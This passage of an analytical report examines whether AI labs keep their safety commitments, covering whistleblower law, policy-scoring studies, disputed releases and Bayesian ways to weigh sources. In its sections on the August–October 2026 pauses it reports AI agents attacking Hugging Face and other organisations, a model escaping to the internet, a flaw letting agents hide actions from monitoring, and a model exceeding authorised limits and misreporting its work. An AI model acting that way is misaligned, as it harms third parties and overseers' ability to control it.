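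The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would reduce the damage whichever account is correct. They would also be useful evidence, because outsiders could compare the next dismissal with a published rule instead of an unwritten norm.

Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI later made METR an embedded assessor, though with a narrow assignment. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Balesni describes how such terms came about. He says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary if Altman had already promised employee-like access, nobody had a good answer. This is one of his more useful claims because the auditors could confirm or deny the bargaining.

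### Unnamed sources

Employees who are afraid to speak publicly may still talk to a journalist who promises not to name them. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, draws on interviews with many current and former employees, some of them unnamed. Anonymity lets people describe events they would lose their jobs for discussing openly. It also prevents readers from judging whether a source attended the meeting they describe, or has a reason to slant the account, such as having lost an argument there. Two anonymous sources who agree may also have heard the story from the same colleague.

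People usually take the risk of talking because they want something to change, so anonymous accounts probably overrepresent conflict. Executives and their allies can also speak anonymously, and their accounts may flatter the company. Hindsight also distorts books. An author who knows that a board dismissed a chief executive in November will look for disagreements from the previous spring, and sources will remember those more clearly than disagreements that led nowhere.

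Unnamed sources can accurately report what a lab did and the reason it gave, as the first report of OpenAI's October dismissals shows. *The Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed people who said that OpenAI had parted with three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with a safety organisation. A spokesperson confirmed that three people had left for mishandling information, and the researchers later identified themselves. Neither the unnamed sources nor anyone who later spoke under their own name could establish whether the stated reason was the real one.

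A reader can give more weight to an anonymous claim about an event than to one about a motive, particularly if the journalist has seen documents. An unnamed source who says "The board met on Tuesday and the model went out on Monday" can later be proved wrong, whereas one who says "Nobody there takes safety seriously" can't be, and so risks nothing by exaggerating.

### More than a thousand signatures

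Signing a joint statement is somewhat safer for employees than speaking out alone. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Wang, one of the signatories, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier labs.

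The signatories chose themselves, so the letter can't show what the average employee thinks. The other 90 per cent or so may have disagreed, never seen the letter, disliked its wording or worried about their careers. Support could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if everyone who agreed signed, to well over half, if fear kept most supporters from signing. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would give a much better estimate of support, even with only a few hundred replies.

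It would also help to know who signed. Forty signatures from a 50-person team that tests models for dangerous abilities would mean something different from forty spread among salespeople and office staff. Some people may also have signed because friends persuaded them, so the 1,386 signatures may represent fewer independent judgements.

Still, the letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of development extended beyond a handful of dissidents. People signed it even though the request could reduce the value of their own shares. It is much weaker evidence about safety practices. A signatory could believe that the whole industry is moving too fast but that a lab's release reviews work well. An employee who refused to sign could also know of a review board that never meets.

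### Whom the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, forbids frontier AI developers from punishing certain ("covered") employees for reporting some kinds of safety problems to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

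Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell them what the company is doing about a report. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This could force a company to present evidence it would prefer to keep private.

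The law covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, who may run some of the tests, and a product manager who learns that executives set the launch date before the test results arrived. Other Californian law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but a symbolic practice may be legal. For example, a lab may break no law by launching over its review board's objections if it never promised the board the power to delay a launch.

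Senate Bill 53 does not protect people who take their concerns to journalists or to an outside evaluator. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had safety jobs, so the law might cover a warning they gave their managers about a catastrophic danger, but it would not cover the same warning sent to Greenblatt on Signal. An embedded evaluator who wants candid answers from staff therefore needs the lab to promise not to punish them, and the staff need some reason to believe that promise.

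## Do labs keep their safety commitments when keeping them is costly?

Many safety commitments are easy to keep at first. A lab that promises not to punish staff who talk to an evaluator gives up nothing until somebody reveals something damaging. Publishing a list of a model's limitations also takes little effort, whereas stopping a training run can let a competitor get ahead. A company that only wanted approval would publish the list and keep training, so a decision that puts the company at a disadvantage is better evidence that it acts on its commitments. But such decisions are rare, and outsiders usually learn about them from the company itself. Researchers have more often studied public documents, which they can collect for many companies at once.

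### Scoring promises made to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers, to report publicly on what models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

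Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

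The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, Anthropic second with 80, and Apple last with 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

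Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, because they list Palantir among the companies that scored zero but give it full marks in a table. Most companies scored zero either way. The averages were 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses and 35 per cent for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams, which required evidence that the company had such a team and gave it enough resources or authority. That indicator comes closest to measuring whether a review board has any power, and 14 of the 16 companies had published too little to satisfy it.

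Other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies belonged to a government-run consortium, which satisfied the indicator for joining an information-sharing forum. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

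These scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. A company that protected its weights well but didn't publish how, to avoid helping thieves, would have scored zero on weight security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think most companies could safely reveal more, since at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the indicators on weight security.

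### Scoring the policies themselves

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish frontier safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve resulting policies against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study came from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. One criterion is whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept, and another is whether it has an executive in charge of risk. A policy scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may" do something.

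Anthropic's policy scored 34 per cent overall, OpenAI's 33 and Cohere's 8, and the median of the twelve policies was 18. A policy combining the best provision from the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. All twelve scored zero on whether the company promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Evaluators were still negotiating this question with OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. The policies did much better at describing how the company decides whether a model goes ahead, and ten of them scored at least 50 per cent on this.

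The scores measure the wording of policies, as Stelling and colleagues recognise. A lab that publishes precise rules for a board that never meets would score higher than a lab whose safety chief has stopped two launches but whose policy says only that the company "may consider appropriate measures". The method also gives credit for having a threshold, even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to document their safety practices publicly, so a low score at least shows that the policy as written describes inadequate risk management. That matters to a regulator or investor who has only the policy to judge by.

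SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy, which came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a company that knows what the scorers value has an advantage. Companies could also avoid a low score by not publishing a policy. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one and so do not appear in the results.

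Eight companies appear in both studies, and their order is similar in each.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Frontier safety policy (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company with many people writing policy documents would tend to do well in both. Promises may also be easier for companies with less at stake. A company that does not expect to build a catastrophically capable model can easily promise to halt development of one. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies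 may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Research teams at a lab compete for computing power, so keeping the promise would mean giving up some that people working on products wanted.

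OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left, and said it would spread the work across its other research. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People who have lost a dispute over resources may exaggerate how little they got, but OpenAI could have published its own usage records in response and did not.

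The wording also made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its supply every year. The promised 20 units would be a fifth of the total then, but 2.5 per cent three years later. OpenAI had not said how much the team would get in any one year, so it could have provided very little in the first ten months without clearly breaking the promise. Dissolving the team made it much harder to argue that the company was still keeping the promise. No written safety policy required or forbade that decision, and no public accident had forced it.

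Reorganisations are harder to interpret when they involve no promised resource. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a handful of people who promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI described the change as routine. The team had no publicly stated power over launches, so disbanding it is weak evidence about how OpenAI makes decisions.

The Preparedness team was more important, because it assessed whether models posed severe or catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A spokesperson said that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on AI self-improvement all report to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over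 New Model*, 2026). The newspaper and the company could be describing the same arrangement, in which several specialised groups share the work that one central team used to do. A researcher would need to find out whether the same tests still take place and whether anyone who runs them can still delay a release.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's own policy

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's policy sets extra requirements for models at this level, which is one below Critical. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that OpenAI evaded one of these requirements. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when companies change or break their safety policies, so she was looking for failures.

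The requirement concerns safeguards against misalignment, or unintended behaviour by the model. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its policy. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that also show "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

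OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the disputed rule in a table of risks and safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI warns that a model with long-range autonomy that can get round the company's technical safeguards could undermine its control of every other danger. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a High model, and makes no exception for models without such autonomy. OpenAI can therefore argue that the rule was meant only for models with long-range autonomy. Its critics have the better argument, because they have the text on their side and OpenAI could not reliably measure that autonomy.

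Whether OpenAI broke the requirement still depends on facts that outsiders lack. The requirement applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so an investigator would have to find out how many employees used the model, what they used it for, and which safeguards were in place. OpenAI chose the reading that let it go ahead. The case is useful because the stricter reading could have delayed a product and no accident had drawn public attention to the rule.

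Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other companies, one of which is Google. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had already been running on this newer model, but she relies on the timing and the scores. Google may also have done the evaluations without publishing them.

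The evidence against xAI is more direct. Its August 2025 policy barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. It later released another model that scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. Engineers may have made that model more honest because of the rule, which would make the rule substantive. But the score would be the same if they had trained it to do well on MASK without making it more honest elsewhere, which would be means–ends decoupling.

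### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability and it could not put the required safeguards in place. It removed this pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. According to *Semafor*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

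Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Everyone who interpreted a test result had a reason to find fault with it if it would force the company to stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His account is fairly credible because it reflects badly on his own work, though it also helps to justify the change.

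If he is right, a strict rule can make the evidence worse. Suppose a lab's policy requires a six-month halt if a model passes a hacking test more than 50 per cent of the time, and a model passes 52 per cent of the time. Staff may rerun the test, question the scoring or ask whether an attacker would really have such good tools. Each step is reasonable in itself, but staff are unlikely to do the same for a model that scores 48. A softer rule would reduce the temptation to challenge unwelcome results, but it would no longer force the lab to stop.

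Anthropic changed its promise openly and published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI, which promised in February 2025 to notify the authorities immediately in certain cases but by August said only that it "may" do so. Anthropic's openness lets others judge its decision but does not restore the commitment. Anthropic blamed competition, which is what makes a pause costly. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

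Removing the pledge made a practical difference only if Anthropic's models would have passed the old policy's limits later in 2026 before the safeguards were ready. In that case, the new version saved the company an expensive halt, but if the safeguards would have been ready in time, it changed only the policy's text.

### The pauses of August 2026

Some of the strongest contrary evidence comes from OpenAI, which held back its work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company first stopped using frontier models in its research systems for any task that could run code or reach the internet. It then built a more restricted way to run code and assessed each task before allowing it to resume.

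OpenAI's second reason to slow down was that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule this out. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI later reported that the run had restarted on 28 August.

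Help Net Security reports that these measures brought significant costs and delays to frontier research. It also reports OpenAI's own estimate that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the model activity being monitored. Outsiders can't calculate what two weeks of training were worth or when Astra would otherwise have come out. The delay was not very long, since OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement.

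OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, which was more cautious than a literal reading of the framework requires. But it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, not all development. The framework allowed the other work to continue if those controls already met the standard OpenAI had to specify. The announcement of 7 August lists the controls but does not state that they did.

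The policy is less clearly responsible for the wider pause in training, which covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the pause, and said it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were outstripping safety, but that is a general promise without a threshold. The first restrictions, on running code and reaching the internet, followed the attack itself.

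The slowdown of Astra is good evidence that a written policy can affect a lab's decisions, but it happened a few weeks after a very public failure. OpenAI had applied the same framework six months earlier, in the disputed case of GPT-5.3-Codex. That February, with no recent disaster, it read a requirement narrowly and released the model. In August, after the attack, it slowed Astra because of a suspicion. The attack may explain the difference, but so may the level of danger, since the framework requires much more at Critical than at High, and two cases are not enough to separate these explanations. A slowdown that a policy required in a quiet year, when nobody outside the lab knew about the danger, would be much stronger evidence.

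### Stopping again in September

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company said it had contained the incident and was using the pause to strengthen its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

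An incident clearly prompted this pause, though the policy may have required it as well. OpenAI had already classified Astra as Critical, and the model's unauthorised access to the internet was evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. However, the framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, and they do not include an escape as a reason to stop training.

Outsiders did not learn that training had resumed until 23 October, 22 days later, so public announcements made the pause look about three weeks longer than it was. OpenAI also says that it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing that activity. The number shows that the company admitted embarrassing facts to the people affected, but not how long each of them waited. To work that out, a researcher would need to know when OpenAI learned of each intrusion and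 when it told the victim. Delay can be innocent, because a company needs time to work out what its agents did, but during that time the victim cannot check its own systems.

Stopping work also doesn't by itself fix the problem. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The pause was substantive, since people at OpenAI stopped training and changed their systems, but its effect on the danger is less certain.

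### Holding back a finished model

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more costly for OpenAI than a fortnight without training. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October. In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI later cited it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. By November, OpenAI was also requiring "safety cases", structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases.

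The explanation does not identify which standard the model failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a written rule required the decision or executives used their judgement. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses do not want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions when managing their files, so the fault made the product worse as well as more dangerous, and OpenAI could sell the original Astra in the meantime. The case is still evidence that a test result changed a launch date, which is rare in the public record. It would be stronger evidence if the fault had made the model more dangerous without making it less useful to customers.

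Anthropic also stopped some of its work. On 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, so, as at OpenAI, the halt followed a failure that had become public. The old pledge to pause can't have required the halt, because Anthropic had removed that pledge six months before. A researcher who looked only for pauses required by policy would therefore miss this one. A lab can evidently stop work without a rule that obliges it to, but it can then also decide not to stop the next time.

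### When a voluntary policy becomes a legal duty

Two sets of rules have reduced that freedom. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own published policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If it materially changes the policy, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The ban on such statements matters most for symbolic compliance, because a lab could once, without legal risk, praise a review board that never met.

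The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. These companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets specified criteria. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. California lets developers decide more of what their safety policies contain.

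This freedom gives a lab a reason to promise less. Shortly before the Californian law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed the framework would probably find that it did. Anthropic was not simply hostile to regulation, since it had supported the law, and lawyers would advise almost any company to keep its legal promises narrower than its aspirations. Policies also weaken for reasons other than the law. xAI had replaced firm promises with "may" by August 2025, before Senate Bill 53 became law.

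The Californian fines are small for companies of this size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. European fines for these developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million on the same revenue. A Californian lawsuit can still hurt a company by forcing it to produce internal records, and several violations would mean several fines. Short and Toffel found that industrial facilities kept their promises more often under close surveillance. If AI labs behave similarly, the number of inspectors may matter as much as the size of the fine.

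Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, as one does for company accounts in the United States, so that auditors no longer judge labs by rules the labs wrote themselves. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has said the law's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practice. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical standards, but does not think this is a reason to let the companies write them.

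Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's policy. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex a few weeks after Senate Bill 53 took effect, and conceded in its safety report that its safeguards might not appear to meet its own standard. If the state took a case like that to court, a judge would have to choose between the words in the company's table and what the company says it meant.

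## How can several biased sources be combined into a finding?

Researchers usually cannot order a lab to produce its records, as a judge can, so they have to work with what they can get from executives, staff, evaluators and published documents. All of these sources are biased, and collecting more evidence of the same kind does not remove the bias. For example, a hundred system cards are as likely as one to present their publishers too favourably. Combining sources helps when their errors have different causes, but researchers also have to know which facts to look for and how much each new account adds to the earlier ones.

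### Errors that point in different directions

Epidemiologists often cannot run experiments on the causes of disease, so they have had to set rules for combining imperfect studies, a method called triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) lists such rules. The approaches must address the same question and have largely unrelated biases, and researchers must allow for differences in timing. They should also state each approach's biases and, where possible, which way each bias pushes the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

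Suppose a former safety researcher and the executive who overruled her both say the company announced a launch date before the review board met. Bias is unlikely to explain their agreement, because although she may want the company to look bad, he has strong reason to deny it. If he does deny it, someone studying the company can next check the date of the announcement.

Three researchers who interview the same five former employees have not triangulated their findings. Lawlor and colleagues similarly argue that applying several statistical methods to one dataset is not triangulation, because the same faulty measurements affect them all. *Triangulation in biomedical research* also warns that methods may agree because they share a bias. An AI lab could easily create such a bias by choosing which evidence outsiders see. If one manager selects both the documents an auditor reads and the staff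 the auditor meets, the staff may confirm the documents for that reason alone.

### Six signs

A fact helps distinguish a substantive practice from a symbolic one only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Complete board minutes are weak evidence, because a powerless board can keep them too. The signs below are harder to produce for show, because most of them require somebody to give up time, money or authority.

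| Sign | What a substantive practice would leave behind | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a launch | A launch that waited because the board refused it, or a drill in which the refusal held | Release logs; interviews with the people who set launch dates |
| Decisions changed by a test result | A new safeguard, date or plan soon after the result arrived | Dated test results and successive versions of the launch plan |
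| How the lab grants exceptions | A written reason, an expiry date and approval from someone outside the launch team | Exception requests, including refused ones; a compliance reviewer |
| What happens under deadline | The usual tests in the final week, or a later launch | An observer in the lab; test logs |
| What happens to objectors | Unchanged pay, duties and prospects after an objection | Personnel records; confidential interviews with current and former staff |
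| Whether anyone consults the records | Engineers who opened an old review and used it in a new decision | Access logs; interviews with engineers |

Published documents rarely settle any of these questions. They can show that a board has a formal power, but the people who would have to obey the board are better placed to say whether it could use that power in practice.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict test of authority. It asks who inside an organisation can stop the training or release of a model, and whether that decision would hold if competitors carried on. People who can only recommend stopping or request a delay do not count. An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the lab has either used or tested under independent observation. The paper says a lab that has done neither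 should admit it, because otherwise it is only claiming to have the authority to stop.

Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in labs keeping more records of decisions. They also argue from older institutions, such as bank supervision, and have not tried their proposals at a lab. But an interviewer can use their question now by asking several people separately who could have stopped the last release. If the product manager names the board and the board's chair names the chief executive, the board probably lacks that power.

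When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, it said that the committee and the full board would have the authority to delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told a reporter that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", according to Fortune (2025). The difference matters because a body that can only request a delay would fail the test in *Who Can Say No?*. Kolter may have been speaking loosely, and a record of one request and the reply to it would be more informative than either statement.

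Exceptions are not suspicious in themselves, as NASA's formal waivers showed. A lab that granted all 40 exceptions its teams requested might review requests carelessly, or its teams might ask only when they have a good case. A researcher could learn more by checking whether teams met the conditions attached to the exceptions. If a team received a 30-day exemption from monitoring and was still using it five months later, the lab was not enforcing the expiry date.

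Counting dismissals would miss other ways a company can retaliate against employees who object. Some Boeing employees carry out checks that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated to the company. In the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), an expert panel found that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs. At an AI lab, a researcher could compare the pay rises of people who objected to launches with those of colleagues in the same jobs who did not object.

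### A board that has never blocked a launch

Kolter declined to tell the reporter whether his committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Even if he had said it never had, that would have proved little. The committee might be powerless, or its members might approve everything because they expect executives to ignore a refusal. But product teams might also fix problems before the committee sees them, or perhaps no model has yet been dangerous enough to refuse.

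A record of no blocked releases is only weak evidence that a board lacks power, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a lab has released ten models. A powerless board would certainly have blocked none of them. A board with real power has a 70 per cent chance of having blocked none, because engineers usually repair a model before the review. Someone who began by thinking the two kinds of board equally likely should lower the chance of real power from 50 to 41 per cent after learning that the board blocked nothing.

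A long list of blocked launches is ambiguous too. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent intervention may reflect vigilant supervision or weak control at earlier stages. They give more weight to how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before anyone had to intervene.

An unused power can also be worth little. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concerns for years. It never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A researcher who asked only whether the regulator had real powers would have been falsely reassured.

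To tell a powerless board from one that influences people because they expect its review, a researcher has to look at what happens before the board meets. If engineers strengthened a safeguard in March, and their messages from that week mention the review due in April, the board changed their conduct. The engineers are better informants on this than the board's members, who never see the problems that others fix before the meeting.

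The lab could also run a drill in which the board receives a realistic file on a model that has failed a test, executives press for release, and an outsider watches whether the model stays locked. If the board members knew it was a drill, it would test the lock and the procedure but not their willingness to defy the chief executive.

Researchers can also look at what happens when a check loses its power. For four centuries the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, who argued against every candidate for sainthood. The Church stripped the office of its power in 1983. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that John Paul II canonised more people than his predecessors of the previous five centuries together. That suggests the office had held candidates back, though a pope who weakens it may also want more saints. A researcher could make the same comparison at a lab that had taken away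 its board's veto, but would have to consider whether the executives who removed it also wanted to do more of what the board might have blocked.

When a company holds back a launch, it may be unclear who made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that, after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", partly because of how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns the company's researchers had voiced. Neither account identifies who made the decision. It could have been Kolter's committee, the safety staff or Sam Altman, so the case does not show that a board can stop a launch against the executives' wishes.

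### Three accounts and a log

Researchers can use Bayes' rule, which gives a way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, to judge how strongly several sources together support an explanation. Political scientists have adapted it to the study of single cases. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise recording testimony as "this person said X" rather than as X. The researcher then asks how likely the person would be to say X under each explanation, given their knowledge and motives.

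The figures in this example are invented. A researcher thinks a lab's review board is equally likely to be substantive or symbolic. A former employee says the board is a sham. Former employees who speak out tend to be critical, so the researcher puts the probability of hearing this at 0.5 even if the board is substantive, and at 0.8 if it is symbolic.

The calculation is easiest with odds. The researcher starts with even odds that the board works, written as 1, and multiplies them by 0.5/0.8 to reflect the critical account, which gives 0.625. To convert the odds back into a probability, the researcher divides them by one plus the odds, and 0.625/1.625 is about 0.38.

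Two more former employees then say the same. If all three accounts are independent, the researcher multiplies the original odds by 0.625 three times, which lowers the odds to 0.24 and the probability to 0.20. But if all three are repeating the story of one meeting that only one of them attended, the second and third accounts add nothing, and the probability stays at 0.38.

The lab's release system also contains a log showing that the lab delayed one launch because the board asked it to. The researcher judges the probability of such a log to be 0.6 if the board works and 0.1 if it does not, so finding the log makes the odds that the board works six times as high.

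| Evidence | Three independent accounts | Three accounts of one event |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts only | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Accounts and log | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The same three people and the same log can therefore leave the researcher either barely leaning towards the view that the board is substantive or fairly confident of it, depending on how the three people know what they know. Dependence between sources matters as much as their number, so a researcher who counts critics without asking whether they saw what they describe first-hand may reach the wrong conclusion even if the critics are honest.

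Real cases usually fall between the two columns. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish three ways witnesses can depend on each other: sharing evidence, talking to each other or having a similar background. In their example, two friends predict a storm. The first prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50 to 68 per cent. The second raises it to 82 per cent if the friends saw different forecasts, but only to 76 per cent if they saw the same one. The second prediction still adds something when they saw the same forecast, because it makes it more likely that the first friend reported the forecast correctly.

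Three people who attended the same meeting can confirm each other's account of it, but not that other meetings went the same way. Dependence between sources can sometimes strengthen evidence, though. Pilditch and colleagues note that repeated readings from one instrument can be worth more than readings from two if nobody knew beforehand whether the instrument was reliable. A researcher could apply this by asking one informant about several launches whose dates are in the logs. If the informant gets those dates right, her account of the one launch without a log deserves more trust.

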